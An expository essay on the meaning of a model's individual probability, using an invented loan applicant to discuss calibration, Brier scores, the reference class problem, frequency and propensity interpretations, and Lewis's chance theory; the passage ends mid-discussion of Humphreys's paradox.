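# What it means for a model's probability about one person to be correct

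## The question, the basic terms and an example

An individual probability is the probability of an outcome for one particular person, rather than the rate of that outcome in a group. Lenders, insurers, doctors and parole boards use individual probabilities, such as the chance that a particular borrower will default, a patient will be alive in five years or a prisoner will reoffend. These numbers increasingly come from statistical models. A model takes recorded information about a person and returns a number between 0 and 1, called a score, which people read as a probability.

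People have long disputed what a probability about one person means, because a person's life happens only once and nobody can rerun it a hundred times and count the outcomes. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) raise the question for loans, graduation and cancer survival in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, and observe that decades of work in several disciplines have not settled it. Gopalan and Hu (2025) write in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that prediction has no well-defined notion of correctness. By contrast, a program that sorts a list is correct if the list ends up in order.

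### Alice and the two models

An invented lender has 10,000 applicants, one of them called Alice. It has two models, A and B, and rejects anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 0.20. Model A gives 0.30 to 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 default, and 0.10 to the other 9,000, of whom 900 default. Model B has the same counts at each score, but it gives 0.30 to a different group of 1,000, which may overlap with A's. Alice is in A's group but not in B's, so the lender rejects her if it uses model A, which gives her 0.30, and lends to her if it uses model B, which gives her 0.10.

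Suppose also that the lender eventually learns whether each of the 10,000 applicants repaid a loan or would have repaid one. Real lenders never learn this about the people they reject, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

Alice will default or not. It is hard to say what would make either model's probability correct, partly because "correct" can mean at least six things here. Suppose the lender uses model B and therefore gives Alice the loan, and she repays it. Was model A's 0.30 correct?

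1. *It matches what happens.* Code default as 1 and repayment as 0. Alice's outcome is 0, and 0.30 is not 0. It is not 1 either, so the score was going to fail this test whatever she did. The test suits decisions better than scores. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call a decision "normatively correct" when it fits the fact the decision maker cares about, in this case whether the applicant would repay. Rejecting Alice would have been incorrect in that sense.

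2. *It matches her true individual probability.* Technical papers often write this as p\* and assume that everyone has one. If Alice's is 0.30, model A was right and model B wrong, and her repaying counts for little against A, since a person with that probability has a 70% chance of repaying. Nobody ever observes p\*, though, and the statistician Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, says flatly that there are no such things.

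3. *It matches the rate in the right group.* Perhaps 30% of applicants with Alice's income default, but only 12% of applicants in her trade. The score passes with one group and fails with the other, and nothing obvious says which group is hers (the reference class problem). *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) adds that if anyone had a method for finding the right group, they could look up its rate and would have no need of the next test at all.

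4. *It belongs to a set of scores that are right on average.* Here model A passes: of the 1,000 people it put at 0.30, 300 defaulted. Model B's 0.10 for Alice passes too.

5. *It is what the evidence warrants.* Suppose a clerk's error put a missed payment in Alice's file, and people with her real features default at a rate of 0.15. Then 0.30 fails, and a rejection based on it fails as well. Freiesleben and colleagues would call that rejection "epistemically" incorrect, and it would remain so even if Alice had gone on to default.

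6. *It is sincerely reported.* A model that computed 0.18 and printed 0.30 would fail, however well the printed number did by the other tests. The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, kept this match between judgement and forecast apart from the match between forecast and weather.

People who disagree about a score are often using two of these senses without noticing. For example, a lender will defend model A by citing the 300 defaults in 1,000, while Alice will cite the loan she repaid, and both have their facts right.

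### Calibration

The fourth sense has a standard definition. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives score v, a fraction v have the outcome, and this holds for every v that the model uses. In symbols, with p(x) for the score of a person with recorded features x, and y for the outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,]=v .$$

Models A and B both satisfy this exactly. If 380 of the 1,000 people in model A's risky group had defaulted instead of 300, model A would have been miscalibrated at 0.30, because that prediction would have been too low by 0.08.

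A model can be calibrated and still be no use for telling one applicant from another. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,200 default, so a third model that ignores the files and gives everybody 0.12 is also calibrated. Alice now has three scores, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, each from a calibrated model. They don't contradict each other, because each is an average over a different group of applicants. Model A's 0.30 describes the thousand people it grouped with Alice, and model B grouped her with other people. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about a day to which one calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, where each figure is an average over a different set of days.

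Calibration also cannot test a single score against a single outcome. A set containing only Alice has a default rate of 0 or 1, so her score of 0.30 differs from that rate by 0.30 or 0.70. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that a single prediction can be calibrated, even approximately, only if it is close to 0 or 1.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade accuracy with one number is the Brier score, the average squared gap between scores and outcomes:

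$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. The score goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate what they thought. He added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice today's version. Ten real forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. On today's scale, the two scores would be 0.095 and 0.21.

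In the invented lender's data, among the 1,000 people model A rates as risky, the 300 defaulters contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each and the 700 repayers contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each, which makes 210. The other 9,000 people contribute 810 (900 × 0.81 plus 8,100 × 0.01). The total of 1,020 over 10,000 people gives a Brier score of 0.102. Model B has the same counts and so the same score. A model that gives everyone 0.12 scores 0.1056, which is worse because the Brier score, unlike calibration, rewards separating risky people from safe ones. Models A and B still tie, even though they put Alice on opposite sides of the lender's cutoff.

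Anyone can compute the squared gap for Alice alone, but the result is hard to interpret. Suppose she has an individual probability and it is 0.30, the value model A gives.

| | Gap² if Alice repays | Gap² if Alice defaults | Average, if her probability is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.30) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Model B (0.10) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Model A does better on average because the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that over many cases no forecasts score better than the true probabilities. But Alice's case happens only once. There is a 70% chance that she repays, and if she does, model B gets the better score even though its probability is less accurate. The squared error for a single case mostly reflects which model gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Höltgen points out that such rules were meant for forecasters who make predictions repeatedly.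 Weather services also forecast repeatedly, and the verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research calls a single probabilistic forecast "difficult to verify" and evaluates sets of forecasts instead.

### Starting from groups or from individuals

So both standard measures apply to groups, while the lender's decision is about Alice. Weather forecasts have the same problem. Researchers once asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means, and Dawid retells some of the answers. Several people thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expect rain. A woman in Berlin pictured a hundred clouds, thirty of them black. Meteorologists mean that rain follows in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. That describes a collection of days, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to know about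 tomorrow.

Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they start from groups or individuals. On a group-first view (Dawid's "groupist"), probability belongs to a collection, as with the default rate among last year's borrowers or the share of heads in a long run of tosses. On an individual-first view ("individualist"), it applies directly to the single case, for instance as the odds at which somebody would bet on Alice's default, or as a physical tendency in her situation. Each kind of theory must then account for the probabilities that the other starts from.

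Going from the group to the individual means applying a rate measured in a group to one person. Dawid's best-known example is Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Applying this figure to Jolie is sound only if she is like the other carriers in every respect that matters, or if whoever makes the judgement knows nothing that sets her apart from them. Dawid finds neither condition fully realistic for actual people, since somebody usually knows a good deal about them.

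The opposite approach starts by giving each person a number, by any method, and then compares the numbers with what happens in groups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes this as the usual practice in machine learning. A model gives Alice a score, and researchers test the model by averaging its scores over many people and comparing the averages with outcomes. Because the test uses only outcomes, it doesn't assume that true probabilities exist. But very different forecasts can pass it. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is right on average there, and so is one who says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry day.

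Dawid then adds stricter checks, which rule out more sets of scores but may never determine the correct probability for Alice. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one person's probability from making predictions about many people at once, and argue that purely statistical tools help only with the second.

### Two worlds that data cannot tell apart

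Both routes meet the same obstacle, which Roth and colleagues isolate in a toy example about rainy days. The version below uses loans instead.

In the first world, each of 10,000 applicants has a probability of default of exactly 1/2, independently of the others. In the second world, a fair coin toss decides each applicant's outcome before anyone applies. Applicants who get heads will certainly default, and those who get tails will certainly repay. About half of the applicants therefore have an individual probability of default of 1, and the rest have 0. Nothing in an applicant's file indicates how the coin landed.

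In the first world, any complete list of who defaulted and who repaid has probability (1/2)^10,000, one factor of a half per applicant. It has the same probability in the second world, where the list copies God's coin tosses. Since the two worlds make every possible set of outcomes equally likely, no analysis of the outcomes can give evidence for one world over the other, even though every applicant's individual probability differs between them.

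The Brier score is blind to the difference as well, and a piece of algebra in Gopalan and Hu's survey shows where it disappears. For any model p, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(y-p^*)^2] .$$

The first part of the average squared error is the model's squared distance from the true probabilities. The second is the scatter of outcomes around those probabilities, which no model can reduce. Suppose the model gives everyone a score of 1/2. In the first world, everyone's true probability is 1/2, so the model is exactly right and the two parts are 0 and 0.25. In the second, each person's true probability is 0 or 1, so the model is as far off as a score of 1/2 can be, and the parts are 0.25 and 0. The lender sees a total error of 0.25 in both worlds.

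The example depends on each person having only one outcome. If Alice could take out the same loan twenty times, with everything reset in between, she would get twenty identical results in the second world and almost certainly a mixture in the first, but no lender can run that experiment. The example also depends on the files holding no clue to who is bound to default, but Dwork and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. Those people may be recognisable in principle, as long as no feasible computation can pick them out noticeably better than guessing. For anyone with limited computing power, a probability of 1/2 for everybody is then still the best available description.

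Outcome data can still show that a set of scores is wrong. Suppose someone could predict new applicants' outcomes with a lower squared error than a score of 1/2 for everyone achieves. Roth and colleagues say that believers in the first world would then have to admit that their model was wrong. But passing this kind of test does not show that a set of scores is the true one.

The same construction works with a biased coin. Each of the thousand people to whom model A gave a probability of 0.30, including Alice, may actually have that probability. Or a coin that lands heads 30% of the time may have settled each of their cases long ago. Model A is equally well calibrated and has the same expected Brier score either way. But in the first case its probability for Alice is exactly right, while in the second her probability is 0 or 1 and both models are wrong.

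## The frequency view, on which only groups have probabilities

On the frequency view, a probability is a rate, meaning the share of cases in a collection that have a given outcome. Anyone can check a rate by counting, and insurers use rates to set prices without predicting which customers will die. Holders of the view conclude that a probability belongs to the whole collection and that no person in it has a probability of their own. They see no problem in the two worlds that we can't distinguish using data, because those worlds differ only in individual probabilities, which they believe don't exist.

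John Venn, a nineteenth-century English logician, argued for the view with an invented John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Statistics can't settle whether Smith will be alive in a year, but they can settle what proportion of men in his circumstances survive the year. Venn proposed replacing the first question with the second, and he understood probability to deal only with the second.

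In the twentieth century the mathematician Richard von Mises took a stricter view, allowing talk of probability only for what he called a collective, a long sequence of similar events that meets two conditions. The share of events with a given outcome must approach a fixed limit, and it must approach the same limit in any part of the sequence that someone selects without using the outcomes. A sequence of borrowers who alternately default and repay is not a collective, because the default rate is 50% overall but 100% among the odd-numbered borrowers.

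Von Mises's example of a class with a probability of death was insured men aged 41 in one country, excluding those in dangerous occupations. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning for us at all" when applied to one of these men, however much we know about the man's health. The same man also belongs to the class of men over 40, and perhaps to the class of smokers over 40, and each class has its own death rate. Narrowing the class doesn't help, because we can keep adding details until he is the only man in it, and a single man is not a collective. Dawid now regards von Mises's mathematical theory as largely of historical interest, but the point about single cases doesn't depend on the mathematics.

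The philosopher Hans Reichenbach agreed that only classes have probabilities, but he saw that people still have to act on single cases. He therefore let them apply a class's rate to one of its members as a wager. If 12% of a class defaults, a lender should bet that Alice, a member of the class, will repay, and should use the 12% to decide how much to stake. The 12% is still not a fact about Alice. The bet is justified because a lender who makes it for everyone in the class will win about 88% of the time.

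### Finite and limiting frequencies

"Rate" has two meanings here. One is the finite frequency, which can be found by counting. If 120 of 1,000 borrowers in Alice's occupation defaulted, the finite frequency of default among them is exactly 0.12. Dawid calls this an enumerative probability, but it fits awkwardly with what people mean by probability. A fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, yet it cannot land heads exactly half the time in 1,001 tosses. Adding one borrower also changes the rate, and in a class of one person the rate can only be 0 or 1.

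Von Mises used the limiting frequency instead. Write $f_N$ for the share of defaults among the first N borrowers in a sequence that never ends. The probability is then the value that this share approaches as N grows:

$$p=\lim_{N\to\infty} f_N .$$

Using the limit removes the jumps, but nobody can observe it. Any finite record is compatible with any limit, because even the first million borrowers don't affect the limit of an endless sequence. Dawid says that even the existence of a limit must remain an assumption, though the steadiness of real frequencies in repeated trials gives it some support.

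Statisticians use the finite frequency to estimate the underlying one and attach a margin of error. For 120 defaults in 1,000, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 14%. The 95% refers to the method, which produces intervals that contain the underlying rate in about 95% of samples.

### Alice's occupation and her postcode

The view now has to tell the lender which rate to use. Suppose its records show the following.

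| Group | People | Defaults | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's occupation | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 10–14% |
| Alice's postcode | 800 | 224 | 28% | 25–31% |
| Both | 25 | 5 | 20% | 9–39% |

The lender's cutoff is 20%, so Alice gets the loan if the lender uses the default rate for her occupation, but not if it uses the rate for her postcode. Among the 25 people who share both, the rate is exactly 20%, so she would get the loan. With a sixth default in that group, the rate would have been 24% and the lender would have rejected her.

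Venn knew of this problem and thought it mild when one class lies inside another, because the smaller class usually fits the person better. The problem is harder when the two classes merely overlap. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. These figures don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen die there or nearly all recover. Likewise, the rates of 12% and 28% in Alice's case are compatible with any number of defaults among the 25.

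Venn observed that an insurer could charge the consumptive Englishman either group's premium and still break even, since each premium is right on average for the people who apply under that description. This stops working when customers see the tables and describe themselves in whichever way is cheaper. A newer standard, multicalibration, requires a model to be calibrated simultaneously for people with the same occupation, people in the same postcode, and people who share both.

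### Rules for choosing the class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class in the table is the 25 people who share Alice's occupation and postcode. But the rate of 5 in 25 may not be reliable, because its interval of 9% to 39% includes both other rates and the lender's cutoff.

If 25 people are too few, the rule doesn't determine which of the two larger groups to use instead, because neither contains the other. The postcode has fewer people, but that doesn't make it a closer description of Alice. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, reports this objection from the philosopher Alan Hájek, along with another, that "reliable" is vague. Buchholz answers that for prediction it can mean leading to accurate predictions, which depends largely on sample size.

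If nothing else limits it, the preference for narrow classes leads to a class of one, and a court once used such a class. Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport carrying 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence showed he had made at least seven earlier trips. His sentence depended on the total he had carried. The trial court multiplied his last load by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms, and the judgment was set aside for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Buchholz recounts that commentators asked why anyone should prefer that class to all smugglers at the airport, or to toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi was also a toll collector there.

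The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a condition that stops the narrowing. A property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if knowing C changes the rate:

$$P(B\mid A, C)\neq P(B\mid A).$$

Salmon would divide the population by every property known to be relevant, and by no others, and use the resulting class, which is the broadest one that is homogeneous in this sense. He would ignore whether someone is a toll collector unless that makes a difference to heroin loads.

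For Alice, the test gives clear results at first. Of all 10,000 applicants, 12% default, and so do 12% of those in her occupation, so occupation alone is irrelevant. Her postcode is relevant, since 28% of applicants there default. But occupation might still matter within the postcode, where 5 of the 25 people in her occupation defaulted (20%), compared with 219 of the other 775 (28%). Even if occupation made no difference there, a group of 25 would have five or fewer defaults by chance about a quarter of the time. So we can't tell from the records whether the homogeneous class is the whole postcode, which would mean rejecting her, or the 25, which would mean lending to her. Each added detail makes the class more like Alice but leaves fewer people from whom to estimate its default rate.

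Statisticians often handle small groups by borrowing data from larger ones. For example, a logistic regression could assume that occupation and postcode each multiply the odds of default by a fixed factor. Fitted to all 10,000 records, this model gives Alice about 30%, which is higher than any rate in the table and happens to equal model A's score. The estimate is this high because, outside her postcode, people in her occupation default slightly more often than everyone else (11.8% against 10.5%), and the model applies that difference to her postcode too. Its margin of error is much narrower than the one for 5 in 25. But the model assumes that occupation has the same effect on the odds in her postcode as elsewhere, and only the records of those same 25 people could test that.

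### Whether other views escape the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem arises for the frequency view and for every other interpretation of probability that gives substantial guidance on how to reason and decide. On the classical interpretation, for example, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The outcomes of tossing two coins can be listed as three cases (no heads, one head, two heads) or as four, if order counts. The probability of exactly one head is 1/3 on the first list and 1/2 on the second, and as Dawid notes, nothing in the theory favours either list.

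Reading probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the difficulty. Dawid imagines Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam, and an assessor who knows nothing that distinguishes the students or the exams from one another. The assessor could use Karl's failure rate in all his other exams, or the other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and neither uses all the results on record. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects similarly to a proposal in medicine to interpret probabilities as credences about individual patients. A doctor with a credence about one patient still has to decide which patients' outcomes should inform it.

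Hájek separates a metaphysical problem, about which probability is really Alice's, from an epistemological one, about which probability the lender should use. He thinks that the metaphysical problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind as a ratio:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)} .$$

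Hájek would start with conditional probabilities instead. "Alice's probability of default" is then incomplete, just as "Alice is taller" is. Her probability is 0.12 given her occupation, 0.28 given her postcode and perhaps 0.20 given both. These statements don't conflict, just as "taller than Ben" and "shorter than Carol" don't. This seems a good answer to anyone looking for the one true group, but the lender still has to act on one of the numbers, and Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

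### Deep networks

Some writers treat choosing a class as choosing a statistical model, with the model's variables corresponding to the properties that define the class. Standard methods add a variable only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Buchholz argues that these methods fail when there are more variables than people. A model that keeps all the relevant variables will overfit, which means it fits accidents of the sample and predicts new cases badly, while a simpler model has to leave relevant variables out.

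Buchholz thinks that deep neural networks, models with many layers of adjustable weights, can sometimes avoid the choice between a narrow class and reliable statistics. Large data sets often record many features for each case, which makes the class narrow, and contain many cases, which makes its statistics reliable. Some very large networks also fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz explains this partly by the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps and tends to end with small ones. He argues that training for accuracy brings in every relevant feature, while the tendency toward small weights reduces the influence of irrelevant ones, so the network arrives at something like Salmon's homogeneous class without anyone choosing it.

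Buchholz uses "solving the problem" to mean finding a well-justified class for making predictions, not a provably correct one. His argument covers only cases where the network works reliably, because training can stop short of the best fit and slight changes to the input can fool some networks. His main example is image classification.

Lending is a much less favourable case, because a photograph's pixels usually leave little doubt about what it shows, while a credit file leaves a lot of doubt about whether the borrower will default. A network that fitted the lender's 10,000 outcomes exactly would have given every past defaulter a 1 and everyone else a 0, and neither number is a rate in any useful class. Small weights also probably do not amount to leaving features out, since a network can keep its weights small by spreading them over many features. Good predictions overall would be a reason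 to use the network, but they would not show that it had found the right class for Alice.

### The dispute over individual margins of error

The frequency view had its most heated practical test in forensic psychology. Courts and parole boards use instruments that sort offenders into risk categories and report how often earlier offenders in each category were violent again. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke accepted that such figures might describe groups, but asked how precise they were for one person. They took their intervals from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which also gives the intervals in Alice's table:

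$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the observed rate, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the group interval they set n to the number of people in the category. For the "individual" interval they kept the group's rate but set n to 1. These are some of their results for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which has nine categories.

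| Category | People | Violent again | Group interval | "Individual" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |

The same step would turn Alice's 5 in 25 into an interval from 1% to 87%. Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that the margins for individuals were so wide "as to render the test results virtually meaningless". If they were right, the same objection would apply to credit scores and medical prognoses.

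Mossman and Sellke, a psychiatrist and a statistician, replied within the year in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* (2007). They objected that the 35% came from 116 people, so a formula with n set to 1 no longer describes anything. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when all anyone knows about a person is the category. A decision maker can't act on unspecified differences within the category. What matters is whether the cutoff for a decision lies inside the group interval. If it lies outside, better data would probably lead to the same decision. If it lies inside, as the lender's 20% does for Alice's group of 25, the decision could well be wrong, but going by the estimate is still the sensible policy.

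Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, admitted conceptual and statistical problems with their procedure but kept their conclusion. They said that anyone who rejects their wide margins is admitting that the margins for individuals are unknown or cannot be calculated, which is no better for a professional who has to defend the test in court.

The fullest rebuttal is *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015). Setting n to 1 while keeping a rate of 35% describes an impossible sample, because one person either reoffends or does not. The formula also fails for a real sample of one. It gives an interval of about 21% to 100% if the person reoffends and 0% to 79% if not. If the true risk is 20%, only the second interval contains it, so the "95%" interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time.

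Their deeper objection is that the formula estimates a group's rate whatever the value of n, and a smaller sample only makes that estimate less precise. Nobody can get an interval for one person's own risk from other people's outcomes, because one outcome per person cannot show whether risks within a category differ, as in the example of the two worlds of loan applicants. Imrey and Dawid therefore call an instrument's figure "individualized", meaning a group rate for people who share certain recorded features, and keep "individual" for a risk that belongs to the person alone.

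Individual risks in that stricter sense can be estimated when the event keeps happening to the same person, as migraines and epileptic seizures do. This isn't possible for violent reoffending, because no court would release someone repeatedly to measure how often they reoffend. Imrey and Dawid therefore agree with Hart and his colleagues that a narrow margin of error for individual risk is unobtainable for violent reoffending. But a clinician's judgement can't provide one either, so anyone who insists on it must give up every kind of risk assessment.

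Group margins, by contrast, narrow with more data. Imrey and Dawid also narrowed them without new data, by fitting one model to all nine categories on the assumption that risk rises steadily from each to the next. The interval for category 5 shrank from 27–44% to 27–35%. By the standard Hart and his colleagues had used, the instrument now distinguished five levels of risk instead of three.

*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) makes Reichenbach's wager concrete with a betting game. Two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next penny drawn comes from the Denver mint. Their past draws match the offender data exactly, so jar 4 has produced 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws. Mary should pay about 17 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the next penny from jar 4 is from Denver. She would be foolish to call every price from 1 cent to 86 cents equally reasonable,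 though that is the range the n = 1 formula gives. Her sister Kathy has heard that Denver pennies grew rarer from year to year, so she uses the draws from all nine jars to estimate each jar's share of Denver pennies. She would gladly pay 17 cents because she expects the true share in jar 4 to be higher.

The game shows that a group rate can guide a decision about a single case. The rate is easy to use here because the sisters know only which jar the next penny comes from. A parole board knows much more about a prisoner than their risk category and has to decide which details matter, much as the lender has to choose between Alice's occupation and her postcode. Imrey and Dawid acknowledge that different instruments can give different risks for the same offender, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one of them.

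## The propensity view, on which each person has a true chance

The philosopher Karl Popper held the frequency view until the 1950s, when he decided that single events can have probabilities of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the change to quantum mechanics. For example, physicists say that a particular radium atom has a 1/2 probability of decaying within 1,600 years. This statement about one atom seems to make sense however many other radium atoms there are.

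The philosopher David Miller recounts that Popper, when he was a frequentist, agreed with von Mises that no single number is the objective probability that a given person will die on a given day. At most, an event could be assigned the frequency of some sequence it belonged to. Popper later saw a problem with this view in an example about dice. Suppose someone throws a loaded die thousands of times, but uses a fair die for two or three of the throws. If a quarter of the throws in the whole sequence are sixes, the probability of a six on one of the fair throws is still surely 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the physical arrangement that produces an outcome, and he called it a propensity.

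A propensity is a tendency that an arrangement can have without ever showing it, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. The American philosopher Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", much as a man has a habit. Popper assigned the tendency to the whole set-up for throwing the die, not to the die alone.

### Long-run and single-case propensities

Donald Gillies divides propensity theories into long-run and single-case theories in *Varieties of propensity* (2000). On a long-run theory, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies when they recur many times, whereas on a single-case theory it is a tendency of one situation at one moment to produce a particular outcome. Gillies defends a long-run version. Popper began with a long-run theory and had moved to a single-case one by 1990.

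The statement that a fair die lands on three with probability 1/6 means different things on the two theories. On Popper's early theory, it means that the set-up has a very strong tendency to produce threes in about a sixth of a long series of throws. On a single-case theory, it means that the set-up has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to produce a three on this throw.

A long-run propensity doesn't help much with Alice. She applies for her loan only once, and someone has to decide which conditions to repeat before anyone can say what would happen if they recurred. Devanesan notes that Gillies himself thinks a probability for an individual case can only be a credence. So only a single-case theory gives "Alice's true chance" a plain meaning. On that theory, her true chance is how strongly her whole situation, at the time the lender decides, tends to lead to default, and a score is correct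 if it equals that chance. This takes the p\* of the technical papers literally.

A tendency of strength 0.30 is harder to explain. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, argues that all of Popper's attempts are circular. We can explain sugar's solubility by saying that it would dissolve in water, but we can't explain a die's fairness by saying that in 600 throws it would land on each number about 100 times. It could land on six every time, and that sequence is as probable as any other. Popper can say only that roughly equal numbers are very probable, which explains propensity in terms of probability. A single-case theory becomes circular even sooner, because a tendency of 0.30 to default leads to a default only with probability 0.30.

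Rosenthal suggests that a propensity theorist could accept chance as a basic concept that nobody can define in simpler terms, or start from how chance ought to affect people's beliefs, as David Lewis did.

### The Principal Principle

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis asks how strongly you should believe that a coin will land heads at noon if you are sure it has a 50% chance of doing so and know nothing else relevant. He expects everyone to answer 50%. The answer is still 50% if you learn that the coin is lopsided and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses but remain certain of the chance, because the earlier tosses are evidence about the outcome only because they are evidence about the chance. If it is already afternoon and a reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads, the answer is close to 100%, because the witness's report is about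 the outcome itself.

Lewis calls evidence admissible if it affects credence in the outcome only by way of the chance. His Principal Principle is then

$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E)=x .$$

Here A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any admissible evidence. C gives a reasonable person's credences before they have any evidence. Evidence about anything that happened before the given time is normally admissible.

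A lender who knew that Alice's chance of default was 0.30 should therefore have a credence of 0.30 that she will default, and the rest of her file, such as her occupation and postcode, would no longer matter. A lender who is unsure of the chance should average the possibilities, weighted by confidence in each. If the lender is 60% confident that the chance is model A's 0.30 and 40% confident that it is model B's 0.10, the lender's credence should be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22, which is just above the cutoff.

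Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. Once they reach the centre at 11:49, it is 100% from then on. Alice's chance of default would rise if she lost her job and drop to 0% once she had made the last payment. So a score can only be right about her chance on a particular date, and by the time the lender learns the outcome, her chance of default is already 0% or 100%.

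### Chances as part of the best system

The Principal Principle is a rule for using chances and doesn't explain what a chance is. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, finds it puzzling that a physical tendency should determine how strongly anyone ought to expect an outcome. After formulating the principle, Lewis developed an account of chance that doesn't rely on such tendencies.

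The entire history of the universe can be summarised by many different systems of laws. Lewis identifies the laws of nature with the system that best balances simplicity, informativeness and, if it includes probabilities, fit with the facts. He identifies chances with the probabilities in those laws. A system fits the facts well if it gives a high probability to what actually happened. A balance is needed because improving a system in one respect often makes it worse in another.

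For example, a universe might contain only 1,000 coin tosses, 500 of which land heads in no obvious order. A list of all the results is very informative but not at all simple. A system that gives heads a chance of 1/2 on every toss can be stated in one line, and it gives the actual sequence a probability of 0.5^1,000. A system that gives heads a chance of 0.9 is just as simple but fits far worse, because it gives the same sequence a probability of only 0.3^1,000.

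Loewer thinks this account makes sense of the Principal Principle. A system's probabilities are informative only to people who let them guide their beliefs, and informativeness is part of what makes the system the best one.

Lewis found what he called a "big bad bug" in the account. Suppose half of the first 500 tosses land heads. If the chance of heads is 1/2, the remaining 500 have a tiny chance of all landing heads. But if they did, three quarters of all the tosses would be heads, and the best system would no longer give heads a chance of 1/2. Anyone certain that the chance is 1/2 should therefore give this run zero credence, but the Principal Principle requires a tiny positive credence. Lewis repaired the Principle by making credence follow the chance conditional on the theory of chance being true, which makes very little difference in ordinary cases.

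Lewis had fundamental physics in mind, and the best system of physics may not assign chances to loan defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by the philosopher Carl Hoefer that also covers everyday regularities, such as the punctuality of trains. This version could presumably cover defaults as well. But Alice's chance of defaulting would then depend on what happens to borrowers in general, so it would no longer be a tendency in her own situation. That would make the view somewhat closer to the frequency view.

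### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot obey the ordinary laws of probability, because those laws let us turn a conditional probability around. Suppose that 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants lose their jobs early in the year, and that 480 of them later default. Of the 9,000 who keep their jobs, 720 default. Suppose also that these rates equal the chances. The chance of default given job loss is then 0.48, and we can easily read this as a propensity, since losing a job tends to make people default. Bayes' theorem now gives the chance of job loss given default:

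$$P(\text{job loss}\mid\text{default})=\frac{0.48\times 0.10}{0.12}=0.40 .$$

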